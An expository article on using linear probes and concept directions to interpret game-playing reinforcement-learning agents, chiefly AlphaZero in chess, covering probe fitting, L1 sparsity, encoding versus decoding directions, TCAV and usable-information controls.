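# Linear probes and concept directions in game-playing reinforcement-learning agents

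## Game-playing networks, activations and concept directions

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a neural network's input from the numbers inside the network. The technique comes from research on language. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to studies published between 2015 and 2018 that tested whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be extracted from a layer of a network. Researchers have since applied it to programs that learn to play games, especially AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, shogi and Go. In chess, they probe for properties a player would recognise, such as whether White has both bishops, whether White can capture the black queen, or whether Black's king is unsafe. When a probe works, its weights also define a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers.

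Researchers can use a concept direction to check what an agent takes into account, and can try to steer the agent by strengthening or weakening the concept while the network runs. If the agent plays better than any human, the direction may also help people learn from it, which is the aim of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

### How AlphaZero learns and chooses a move

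In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In a puzzle such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto target squares, the reward comes from the puzzle. In chess, it comes from the result of the game, and the agent can play against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned this way. AlphaZero started with random parameters and the rules, played both sides, and scored each finished game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

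The part that learns is a policy-value network, a neural network with two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for every move. The value $v$ is a single number, the result the network predicts for the player to move.

AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. During training each search consists of 800 simulations, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) splits a simulation into three phases:

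- Selection. The program walks down the tree from the current position. At each step it favours moves with a high average value so far, a high probability from the policy, and few earlier visits.
- Expansion. Where the tree ends, the program adds the legal moves as new branches. The network evaluates the position there and returns a value, along with probabilities for the new moves.
- Backpropagation. The program carries that value back up the path and updates the average of every move on it.

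After the last simulation, the program samples a move in proportion to visit counts if it is training, or plays the most visited move if it is in a match. A rollout is any line of successive positions in the tree.

The policy proposes candidate moves, the value estimates how good a position is when the search has not played it out to the end, and the search checks both against concrete continuations. Schut and colleagues compare this to a human player who picks a couple of candidate moves on general principles and then calculates. They add that some positions, including many endgames, can be resolved only by calculation. The network still greatly reduces the amount of search needed. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it played against, and that AlphaZero lost none of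 their 100 games.

The search also serves as the network's teacher. Its visit counts form a second distribution over moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which tends to be better than $\mathbf{p}$ because, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains, the visits pile up on the moves with the highest values. Training pulls $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ towards the actual result $r$ by minimising

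$$(r - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better games to learn from. In chess this loop ran through 44 million games in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips.

The version of Stockfish from that time scored a position as a weighted sum of features that its programmers had written by hand, including the bishop pair and king safety. Anyone can find these features in its source code. AlphaZero's source code contains no such list, so a researcher who wants to know whether the network has anything similar must look at the numbers it computes.

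### One position on its way through the network

In an example middlegame position, White is to move and has both bishops, while Black has traded one off. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaZero's architecture in detail.

The input is a stack of 119 planes, each an 8×8 grid that matches the board. Twelve planes record where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side. For example, when White has two bishops, the plane for White's bishops holds two ones and sixty-two zeros. Two more planes count repetitions of the position. The network receives these fourteen planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it, 112 in all. The last seven planes give the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. The full input is 8×8×119 = 7,616 numbers, and it always shows the board from the point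 of view of the player to move.

Next comes a long chain of layers, nearly all of them residual blocks. A residual block takes the previous layer's output, computes a correction to it and adds the two:

$$\mathbf{z}^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{z}^{l-1} + g^{l}(\mathbf{z}^{l-1})\big)$$

The function $g^l$ consists of two convolutions, which compute each square's new numbers from that square and its immediate neighbours. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each block adds to its input, so much of what an early layer computes can remain in later layers. Every layer outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 8×8×256 = 16,384 numbers.

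McGrath and colleagues count 20 such layers, while Schut and colleagues count 19 residual blocks. The difference probably comes from how they count, since the formula above holds in McGrath and colleagues' network only from layer 2 onwards. The same layer number may therefore refer to different layers in the two papers.

After the last of these layers, the network splits into two heads. The policy head outputs 8×8×73 = 4,672 numbers, one for each combination of a starting square and a type of move, and the program sets the numbers for illegal moves to zero. The value head outputs $v$.

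### Activations, concepts and directions

Each of the 16,384 numbers that a layer outputs for our position is an activation. Together they form a vector $\mathbf{z}$, and the set of all the vectors that the layer can produce is its latent space. One position gives one point in that space. (AlphaZero's points all lie in one corner of it, because ReLU removes negative values and the program also caps each activation at 15.)

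A concept is a measurable property of a position or a sequence of positions. McGrath and colleagues treat it as a function $c$ from the input to a number. For the bishop pair, $c = 1$ if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and $c = 0$ otherwise. Other concepts take many values, such as mobility, which scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. These concepts are static, meaning that a single position determines their value. Schut and colleagues are more interested in dynamic concepts, which appear only across a sequence of positions. They illustrate the difference with a car, where being on the highway is a static concept and accelerating is a dynamic one.

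A linear probe takes the activations, multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$$

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts the result into a probability. The researcher chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to make the output match the concept's known value on many positions, then tests the probe on positions not used in the fitting. Fitting the probe does not change the network's activations.

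A researcher may also use the weights $\mathbf{w}$ as a concept vector, a direction in latent space that represents the concept. Its inner product with $\mathbf{z}$ scores how strongly the concept is present. In a toy layer with three units, a concept vector (1, −1, 0.5) gives the activations (2, 0, 1) a score of 2.5 and the activations (0, 2, 1) a score of −1.5. A direction can combine thousands of units, so no single unit has to represent the bishop pair.

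Because the input already determines everything about the position, it is unclear what it means for a layer to hold a concept. For example, a probe on the raw input could detect the bishop pair almost perfectly by counting the ones in a single plane, so finding it in layer 10 is little evidence of what the network has computed.

A linear probe on a chess network's input piece planes cannot reliably tell whether White can capture the queen. Take four positions that differ only in whether a white rook is on a1 or e1 and whether a black queen is on a8 or e8, with clear lines and no other white piece able to reach the queen. White can take the queen in the two positions where the rook and queen share a file (a1 with a8, e1 with e8) but not in the other two. A linear score on the piece planes gives each piece on each square a fixed number of points and adds them up. Together, the two capture positions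 contain the same pieces on the same squares as the two non-capture positions, so the two pairs have the same total score. No threshold can then have both capture positions above it and both others below. If a probe on a later layer separates them, the layers in between have done some nonlinear computation.

McGrath and colleagues make the general point in terms of information theory. A layer cannot add information about the position that was not in the input, but it can put the information that is there into a form that a method with little computing power, such as a linear probe, can use.

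### Three strengths of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in latent space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and they complain that authors have not consistently treated it as something evidence could refute. Part of the trouble is that it can mean at least three things:

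- The readout claim: a linear probe can recover the concept from a layer's activations.
- The use claim: the network itself works with that direction, so its policy or value depends on how far $\mathbf{z}$ extends along it.
- The universality claim: the network encodes all, or nearly all, of its concepts in this way.

A successful probe supports only the claim that a concept can be read out from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, relay a sceptic's argument that any network that learns to predict the products of a complex process will develop internal quantities that correlate with the variables of that process. Such a correlation can exist even if the network doesn't use it.

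AlphaZero's architecture adds a more specific reason to doubt that the network uses a direction just because a probe finds it. A probe sums over all 64 squares at once, while each convolution in the next block takes input only from a 3×3 patch. The probe can therefore find a direction that no unit in the next convolution could read. To support the claim that the network uses a direction, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations along it in the running network and checking whether the moves change as predicted.

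Lee and colleagues describe a similar distinction in Park and colleagues' work on language models, between measuring a concept with a probe and modifying it by adding a vector. Park and colleagues also proved that a suitable inner product unifies the two. Their proof covers only the last layer before a language model's output, so it doesn't justify concluding that a chess network uses a concept because a probe can read it from a middle layer.

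The universality claim is the easiest to refute. If the claim is that all concepts are directions, a single concept with a different encoding disproves it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) words it as "all or the vast majority", which allows a few exceptions. The usual "weak" version in the literature is only that some concepts are directions, and Lee and colleagues doubt that this is specific enough to be called a hypothesis.

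A failed linear probe does not settle how a layer stores a concept, because the layer might build its activations by adding concept vectors together and a linear probe might still fail to recover each concept from the sum. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear recovery as separate assumptions, and proves that linear and nonlinear decoding differ in how much they can achieve.

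Lee and colleagues' remedy is to state the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data every time. "AlphaZero encodes king safety linearly" is then shorthand for something like "at one layer of one trained network, a linear probe recovers Stockfish 8's king-safety score on positions from human games."

### Why games suit the method

Probes need labels, which people have to supply by hand in most fields but a program can compute in chess. McGrath and colleagues took the component scores of Stockfish 8's evaluation and wrote 116 further concepts, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure, then computed them automatically for positions from 100,000 games. Each function always returns the same value for the same position, but Stockfish's formula for king safety may not capture what a grandmaster means by the term. Games also allow clean comparisons. Schut and colleagues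 built examples with and without a given piece by removing it from the board.

The second advantage is that AlphaZero learned without human games, so any human concept found in its network must have come from the rules and its own play. Image classifiers learn from categories that people chose, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so human concepts inside them may be copied from that data. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero for this reason and because, with search, it plays at a superhuman level.

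That argument has limits. The input planes already separate the pieces by type and encode castling rights, so AlphaZero did not have to discover what a bishop is. The researchers also chose which concepts to look for, and a successful probe for one of them does not show that the network organizes the game into the same concepts people do. The argument also does not apply to every chess network, since one trained on human games may have learned its concepts from those games.

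## Fitting a linear probe and taking a direction from it

Fitting a linear probe is a standard regression, but the probe's score and direction depend heavily on how the researcher builds the data set and how strictly they limit the weights.

### Building the data set

McGrath and colleagues drew their 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive and recorded AlphaZero's activations for every position, along with the concepts' values. They then went through these steps:

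- Remove duplicates. They compared positions by their FEN strings, a standard one-line text notation for a chess position. Many games share their opening moves, so without this step the same position could turn up in both the training data and the test data.
- Balance the classes. For yes-or-no concepts they kept equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. If 2% of positions have the concept, a probe that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time on unbalanced data but only half the time on balanced data.
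- Split the data. Probes for concepts with many possible values had 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, balancing left between 50,363 and 100,000 training positions, because some concepts are rare.
- Fit and score. They fitted the weights on the training positions, used the validation positions to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, and computed the final score on the test positions.

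The fit was repeated for every layer and for many versions of the network saved during training. Since the data set stayed the same, any difference in accuracy between layers or versions has to come from the network.

McGrath and colleagues sampled individual positions rather than whole games, so two positions one move apart in the same game can land on opposite sides of the split. With 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, this should seldom matter. It could matter more for a rare concept, because balancing probably uses most of the available positive examples, and those tend to be consecutive positions from the same game.

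Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained agents on 4×5 and 6×6 chess boards, for which no database of human games exists. They generated positions by playing saved versions of the agents against each other, with noise added to the move choices to vary the games. They kept a random tenth of the positions, continued until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept, and held back 20% for scoring. This method can produce as much data as a researcher wants, but the positions reflect the agents' own style of play.

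Labels can also depend on what happens later. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8×8 grid. One of their concepts is the direction in which the agent will push the next box off a given square, or NEVER if no box will leave that square again. The current position alone is not enough to compute this label, so they ran the agent to the end of each puzzle and then labelled the earlier positions. They trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of puzzles.

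### What the fit minimises

For a concept with many possible values, such as mobility, McGrath and colleagues chose the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_i + b - c_i\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

where $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the activation vector for position $i$ and $c_i$ is the concept's value there. The first term is the mean squared error. The second is the L1 penalty: $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets how much the fit pays for them.

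For a yes-or-no concept, the probe passes its output through the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability. Ordinary logistic regression, with the same penalty on its weights, then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[c_i\log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1, \qquad p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_i + b)$$

McGrath et al. and Hammersborg and Strümke both use the squared error $(p_i - c_i)^2$ in place of the logarithmic loss. The squared error for one position is at most 1, while the logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probe's probability for the wrong answer approaches 1. A few mislabelled positions therefore distort the fitted probe less under the squared error.

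McGrath and colleagues tried $\lambda$ = 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for concepts with many values, and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts. They kept whichever value worked best on the validation positions.

### Scoring the probe

For concepts with many values, the score is the coefficient of determination, computed over the test positions:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g(\mathbf{z}_m))^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

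Here $g(\mathbf{z}_m)$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the concept's mean. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean gets 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescale the accuracy so that guessing also gets 0:

$$s = 2\times(\text{share of positions classified correctly}) - 1$$

A probe that is right on 90% of a balanced test set therefore gets $s = 0.8$. McGrath and colleagues chose this scale to compare the two kinds of concept directly, but the scores measure different things. An $r^2$ of 0.8 means that the probe's squared error is a fifth of the error from always predicting the mean. McGrath and colleagues also say that no score between 0 and 1 marks the point at which a concept is definitely present. They learned more from comparisons, such as a sharp rise in score from one layer to the next, and fitted probes to the raw input and to random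 numbers as controls.

Bush and colleagues scored their probes by macro F1 instead of accuracy because most squares in a Sokoban puzzle have the value NEVER. For each class, F1 combines precision (the fraction of the probe's predictions of that class that are right) with recall (the fraction of the true cases that it identifies), and macro F1 is the plain average over the classes. If 80% of squares are NEVER and a probe predicts NEVER everywhere, its accuracy is 80%. But its F1 is 0.89 for NEVER and 0 for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is only 0.18.

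### What the L1 penalty does with 16,384 inputs

A whole-board probe on one AlphaZero layer has 16,384 weights and is trained on at most 100,000 positions. Without a penalty, it could fit chance patterns in those positions. McGrath and colleagues also wanted a probe with limited capacity, so that a good score would reflect structure in AlphaZero's activations.

The L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty increases at a constant rate $\lambda$ as a weight moves away from zero, so the weight stays at zero unless moving it reduces the prediction error faster than that. A penalty on squared weights increases very slowly near zero, so it usually leaves many small weights instead. When two units carry nearly the same information, an L1 probe may use one and give the other a weight of zero, so a zero weight does not show that a unit is unrelated to the concept.

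With this penalty, McGrath and colleagues found that a probe could often predict a concept accurately from a small fraction of a layer's units, and they took this as a sign that parts of the network specialise. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, especially when the network stores a concept separately for each square.

McGrath and colleagues explain the problem with a hypothetical channel. A layer outputs 256 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken over the whole board. Suppose this channel is positive on the opposing queen's square whenever the player can capture the queen, and zero everywhere else. The channel shows whether the queen can be captured in any position, but captures are possible much more often on some squares than on others, and a sparse probe may give weight only to the squares where they are common.

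A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Let the channel output 1 on the square of a capturable queen, assume the opponent has only one queen, use the least-squares objective and fix $b$ at zero. A weight of 1 on each of the channel's 64 activations would recover the concept perfectly. At most one of those activations is ever nonzero, so the objective splits into a separate problem for each square $k$:

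$$\min_{w_k}\; p_k(1-w_k)^2 + \lambda|w_k| \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_k = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{\lambda}{2p_k}\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of positions with a capturable queen on that square. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a square with 4% of the positions gets a weight of 0.875, and a square with 0.4% gets zero. If the queen is capturable on the rarer square, the probe's output is the same as if there were no capture at all, although the network marks both squares equally clearly.

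The result also depends on the scale of the activations. If the same channel output 10 instead of 1, a weight of 0.1 would be enough. The penalty would then be ten times smaller, and the rarer square would keep most of its influence. An L1 probe therefore tends to select units with large activations, unless the researcher first puts all units on the same scale.

Sparsity seems to matter when probing AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues' probes could easily recover the number of either side's pieces at every layer, including the input. An unpenalised linear probe could therefore also recover the difference between the two counts, by subtracting one from the other. But their sparse probes could predict the difference only after the network had trained, and did better in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the penalty forces the probe to use a limited part of the input, and that later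 layers store the difference more compactly. They also suspect that sparsity partly explains why so many low-scoring concepts are about pawns, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

Even without a penalty, a probe can score low in early layers because each convolution reaches only neighbouring squares. Tracing a bishop's diagonal across the board takes several layers, so an early-layer probe can only detect captures where the attacking piece is close to the queen.

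### Probes that work square by square

Bush and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing concepts that have a value for each square. Their agent, DRC, has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers per square. A 1×1 probe uses the 32 numbers at one square to predict one of five classes for that square: up, down, left, right or NEVER. It has 32×5 = 160 weights, which are the same for all 64 squares. A 3×3 probe also uses the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights.

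A square-by-square probe uses the same weights on every square, so an example on one square helps train it for all the others. In the queen example, it would need only one nonzero weight to detect a capturable queen on any square, so a penalty could not remove the rare squares one at a time.

The 3×3 probes did much better than the 1×1 probes on the raw puzzle, but only slightly better on the agent's activations. Bush and colleagues concluded from this that the agent stores these concepts at the squares they describe.

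Probing square by square requires a network that keeps a grid aligned with the board, and a concept that makes sense for a single square. The bishop pair is not such a concept, because it depends on two bishops that can stand anywhere. A researcher could use a square-by-square probe to find each bishop and then combine the outputs, but the combining would happen outside the network.

### Three ways to get a direction

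The probe's weights $\mathbf{w}$ are the easiest direction to use because the researcher already has them. They point in the direction that increases the probe's output fastest. Bush and colleagues used them as concept vectors. To make the agent represent a square as "push right", they added the probe's weights for that class to the 32 activations at that square.

**Difference of class means.** The researcher averages the activations over positions with the concept, averages them again over positions without it, and subtracts:

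$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{c=1} - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{c=0}$$

The difference in means needs no fitting and has no penalty to choose. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derive it by reversing the regression, so that the concept predicts each activation. The slope for activation $j$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(z_j, c)/\mathrm{Var}(c)$. If the concept is coded 0 or 1 and a share $q$ of positions has it, the covariance is $q(1-q)$ times the difference in means and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so the slope equals the difference in means. For a concept with many values, such as mobility, the researcher can use the slopes as the direction.

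Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects examples of a concept, such as photos of striped things, and a set of random photos, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, so it is also a vector of probe weights. The main difference from McGrath and colleagues' method is that examples define the concept instead of a computed function. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images.

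A concept defined by examples can include other features the examples share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photos.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a way to test whether the network's output depends on the direction, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Let $h(\mathbf{z})$ be one of the network's outputs, computed from the activations at the chosen layer, and let $\mathbf{v}$ be the CAV scaled to length 1. The directional derivative

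$$S(\mathbf{z}) = \nabla h(\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

measures how fast the output would change if the activations moved a tiny step along $\mathbf{v}$. The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which $S$ is positive. For the image classifier, $h$ might be the network's score for "zebra", and the inputs would be zebra photos. For AlphaZero, $h$ could be the value $v$, and a TCAV score of 0.9 for the bishop pair would mean that a small step along its direction raises the predicted result in 90% of the chosen positions.

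Any two sets of examples produce some CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time, and kept the concept only if a t-test showed that the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. The score uses only the sign of $S$, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score as high as one with a large effect. The derivative describes only the effect of very small steps, and a large change may affect the output differently.

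### Why decoding and encoding directions differ

Suppose a layer has two units, and that two features determine their activations. One is the concept $c$, again the bishop pair. The other is an unrelated feature $n$, such as whether the player is ahead in material. The layer adds them like this:

$$\mathbf{z} = c\,(1,0) + n\,(1,1)$$

The first unit outputs $c + n$ and the second outputs $n$. When the concept switches on and $n$ stays the same, the activations move by (1, 0), which is the concept's encoding direction.

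A probe has to undo the mixing to recover $c$, which it can do exactly by subtracting the second unit from the first. Its weights are then (1, −1). This decoding direction is 45° away from the encoding direction.

| $c$ | $n$ | Activations $\mathbf{z}$ | Score along (1, −1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
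| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The probe's weights, (1, −1), are clearly better than (1, 0) for detecting the concept. Scores along (1, −1) always match $c$, but scores along (1, 0) do not, because a player with the bishop pair and no material lead gets the same score as one with a material lead and no bishop pair.

The encoding direction is better for changing the concept. Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises $c$ by 1 and leaves $n$ unchanged. Adding (1, −1) gives $(c+n+1,\; n-1)$, which is what the layer would produce if $c$ were 2 higher and $n$ were 1 lower. Halving the step still lowers $n$ by half as much as it raises $c$. If the agent chose a different move after a step of either size along (1, −1), the researcher could not tell whether the bishop pair or the material caused it.

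Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used an example of this form to warn brain researchers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives both sensors equally large weights, so a researcher who reads the weights as a map would wrongly conclude that the brain signal reaches both. In another example, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a sensor with no information about the signal as to the sensor that has it. The informative sensor alone correlates at 0.83 with the right answer, and the two combined correlate at 0.92, so the large weight is useful, but only for cancelling noise.

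Haufe and colleagues show how to turn the weights of a linear probe into an encoding direction. For a single concept, with $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations, the formula is

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z})}$$

In the two-unit example, with $c$ and $n$ independent, $\Sigma\mathbf{w} = (\mathrm{Var}(c), 0)$ and the probe's output has variance $\mathrm{Var}(c)$, so $\mathbf{a} = (1, 0)$, which is correct. An unpenalised least-squares probe has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{z}, c)$, while the difference of means is $\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{z}, c)/\mathrm{Var}(c)$. They therefore have the same direction if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and usually have different directions otherwise. In AlphaZero, each convolution combines information from neighbouring squares, so many activations are likely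 to be correlated.

This does not affect McGrath and colleagues' accuracy scores, because they built their probes for decoding, but it matters for anyone who uses the weights to steer an agent. Adding $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations always raises the probe's output by $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$, so steering with probe weights can succeed even if the weights also disturb other features.

### How the penalty and correlations change the direction

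The L1 penalty changes the direction of the weights as well as their size. In the two-unit example, let $c$ and $n$ be independent coin flips and leave the constant $b$ unpenalised. For small $\lambda$, the least-squares probe has weights $(1-4\lambda,\; -1+6\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ these are (0.6, −0.4), and $r^2$ falls from 1 to 0.8. At $\lambda = 1/6$ the second weight reaches zero and stays there for larger $\lambda$. The probe at $\lambda = 1/6$ happens to point exactly along the encoding direction, but its $r^2$ is only 0.44. Two researchers with the same network and positions could therefore report different directions just because they chose different penalties.

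The difference of means gives (1, 0) only if $c$ and $n$ are independent. In real games they may not be, since a player who still has both bishops has often lost fewer pieces. Suppose the player is ahead in material in 75% of positions with the bishop pair and 25% of positions without it. The average activations are (1.75, 0.75) with the concept and (0.25, 0.25) without it. Their difference is (1.5, 0.5), which is tilted about 18° from (1, 0) towards the direction for material. Haufe and colleagues' formula gives the same tilted direction, because it also relies on covariances in the data. The unpenalised probe still has weights (1, −1), so it recovers $c$ as well as before.

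These errors also affect TCAV. Suppose an output of the network depends only on material, so that $h = n$. Then $h$ equals the activation of the second unit, and its gradient is (0, 1). The directional derivative along (1, 0) is 0, which is correct because the bishop pair has no effect on this output. Along (1, −1) it is negative in every position, so TCAV with probe weights would wrongly show that the bishop pair always lowers the output. Along the tilted direction (1.5, 0.5) it is positive, so TCAV would wrongly show that the bishop pair raises the output.

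*A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a similar failure in an image classifier. All the vertical lines in its data were red and all the horizontal lines were green. The classifier learned to tell the lines apart by orientation, but TCAV still gave colour a high score.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Pahde and colleagues compared classifier weights with the difference of means, using images in which they could control the concept. They inserted timestamps into photos of skin lesions and brightened X-rays of hands, so they had each image with and without the concept. The change in activations between the two versions gave them a true encoding direction. In every convolutional layer of one network, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the classifier weights were, while the weights separated the two groups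 of images better. The comparison partly favours the difference of means by design, since it and the reference direction both average the same kind of change.

Pahde and colleagues avoided that problem in a further test with artificial images of birds. One body part defined each species and every other part was random, so a good classifier had to use that part. TCAV fully detected this dependence in all three networks they tried when it used the difference of means, but in only one when it used classifier weights.

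They also used the directions to train networks to ignore the inserted timestamps. In one network, the timestamp's share of the evidence for a prediction fell from 62% to 26% when the direction was the difference of means, but only to 54–60% when it came from a classifier's weights. No method made much difference in the two other networks.

Schut and colleagues also made such pairs by editing chess boards, but it is hard to change one concept alone. Removing a bishop ends the bishop pair but also leaves the player with one fewer piece. Replacing the bishop with a knight keeps the material roughly the same but changes which squares the player attacks. These two edits can give different encoding directions for the bishop pair, so the researcher has to state what stayed the same.

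## Testing whether the network holds and uses what a probe finds

A probe can predict a concept accurately even if the network never computed it. The probe may be computing the concept itself from the piece positions, or it may be detecting something else that usually occurs with the concept. Even if the network does compute the concept, it may not use the concept to evaluate positions and propose moves.

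### Information and usable information

No layer can hold more information about a concept than the position itself, a rule known in information theory as the data-processing inequality:

$$I(c;\, s) \;\ge\; I(c;\, \mathbf{z}^1) \;\ge\; I(c;\, \mathbf{z}^2) \;\ge\; \dots$$

The mutual information $I(c; x)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $x$ reduces the uncertainty about the concept $c$.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied the language model BERT and assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Likewise, if no two positions produced the same activations at layer 20 of AlphaZero, that layer would contain full information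 about every static concept, including ones that no player has thought of. A perfect probe would find them all, so we would learn about chess from it rather than about AlphaZero.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They accept that people who prefer simple probes usually want to know something else, namely how easy the information is to extract. They knew of only one possible definition of that, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It measures information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

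$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{z} \to c) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(c) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid \mathbf{z})$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid \mathbf{z})$ is the lowest average of $-\log_2 p$ that any allowed predictor can reach, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gives to the correct answer. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(c)$ is the same quantity for predictors that do not see $\mathbf{z}$. Usable information can grow from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which creates no information in the ordinary sense but lets a reader use the information already there.

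In the earlier example, a white rook is on a1 or e1 and a black queen is on a8 or e8, and we assume the four positions are equally likely. The board determines whether White can take the queen, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. A linear probe on the piece planes can do no better than assigning every position a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If a later layer has a unit that is active only when the capture is possible, the linearly usable information in that layer is 1 bit.

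McGrath and colleagues answer the data-processing argument in the same way. Their $r^2$ scores fit the definition of usable information well, because Xu and colleagues prove that for linear regression with a fixed error variance, usable information equals $R^2$ times the variance of the concept. A low score doesn't show that a layer lacks information about the concept. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a layer that encodes a concept very nonlinearly can have high mutual information with it but little usable information.

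### Raw inputs, untrained networks and random targets

A probe on a layer is evidence about the network's computation only if it does better than the same kind of probe on the raw input. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, ran this control on language models that play simple games against an opponent with a hidden strategy. A linear model given only the game record did nearly as well as the activation probes at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is nearly a count of past moves. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, both of which depend nonlinearly on the record. The activation probes' good scores on those two targets therefore required some computation by the language model.

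A probe on AlphaZero's activations can outperform one on the raw input even if the network has not learned the concept, because each layer gives the probe more than twice as many numbers. McGrath and colleagues note that the layers have this size advantage even before training. Random weights followed by ReLU can also produce useful nonlinear features by accident, such as a unit that is active only when there is a rook on a1 and a queen on a8. An untrained network of the same architecture is therefore a fairer baseline, and McGrath and colleagues include one by probing versions of the network saved from the start of training onwards.

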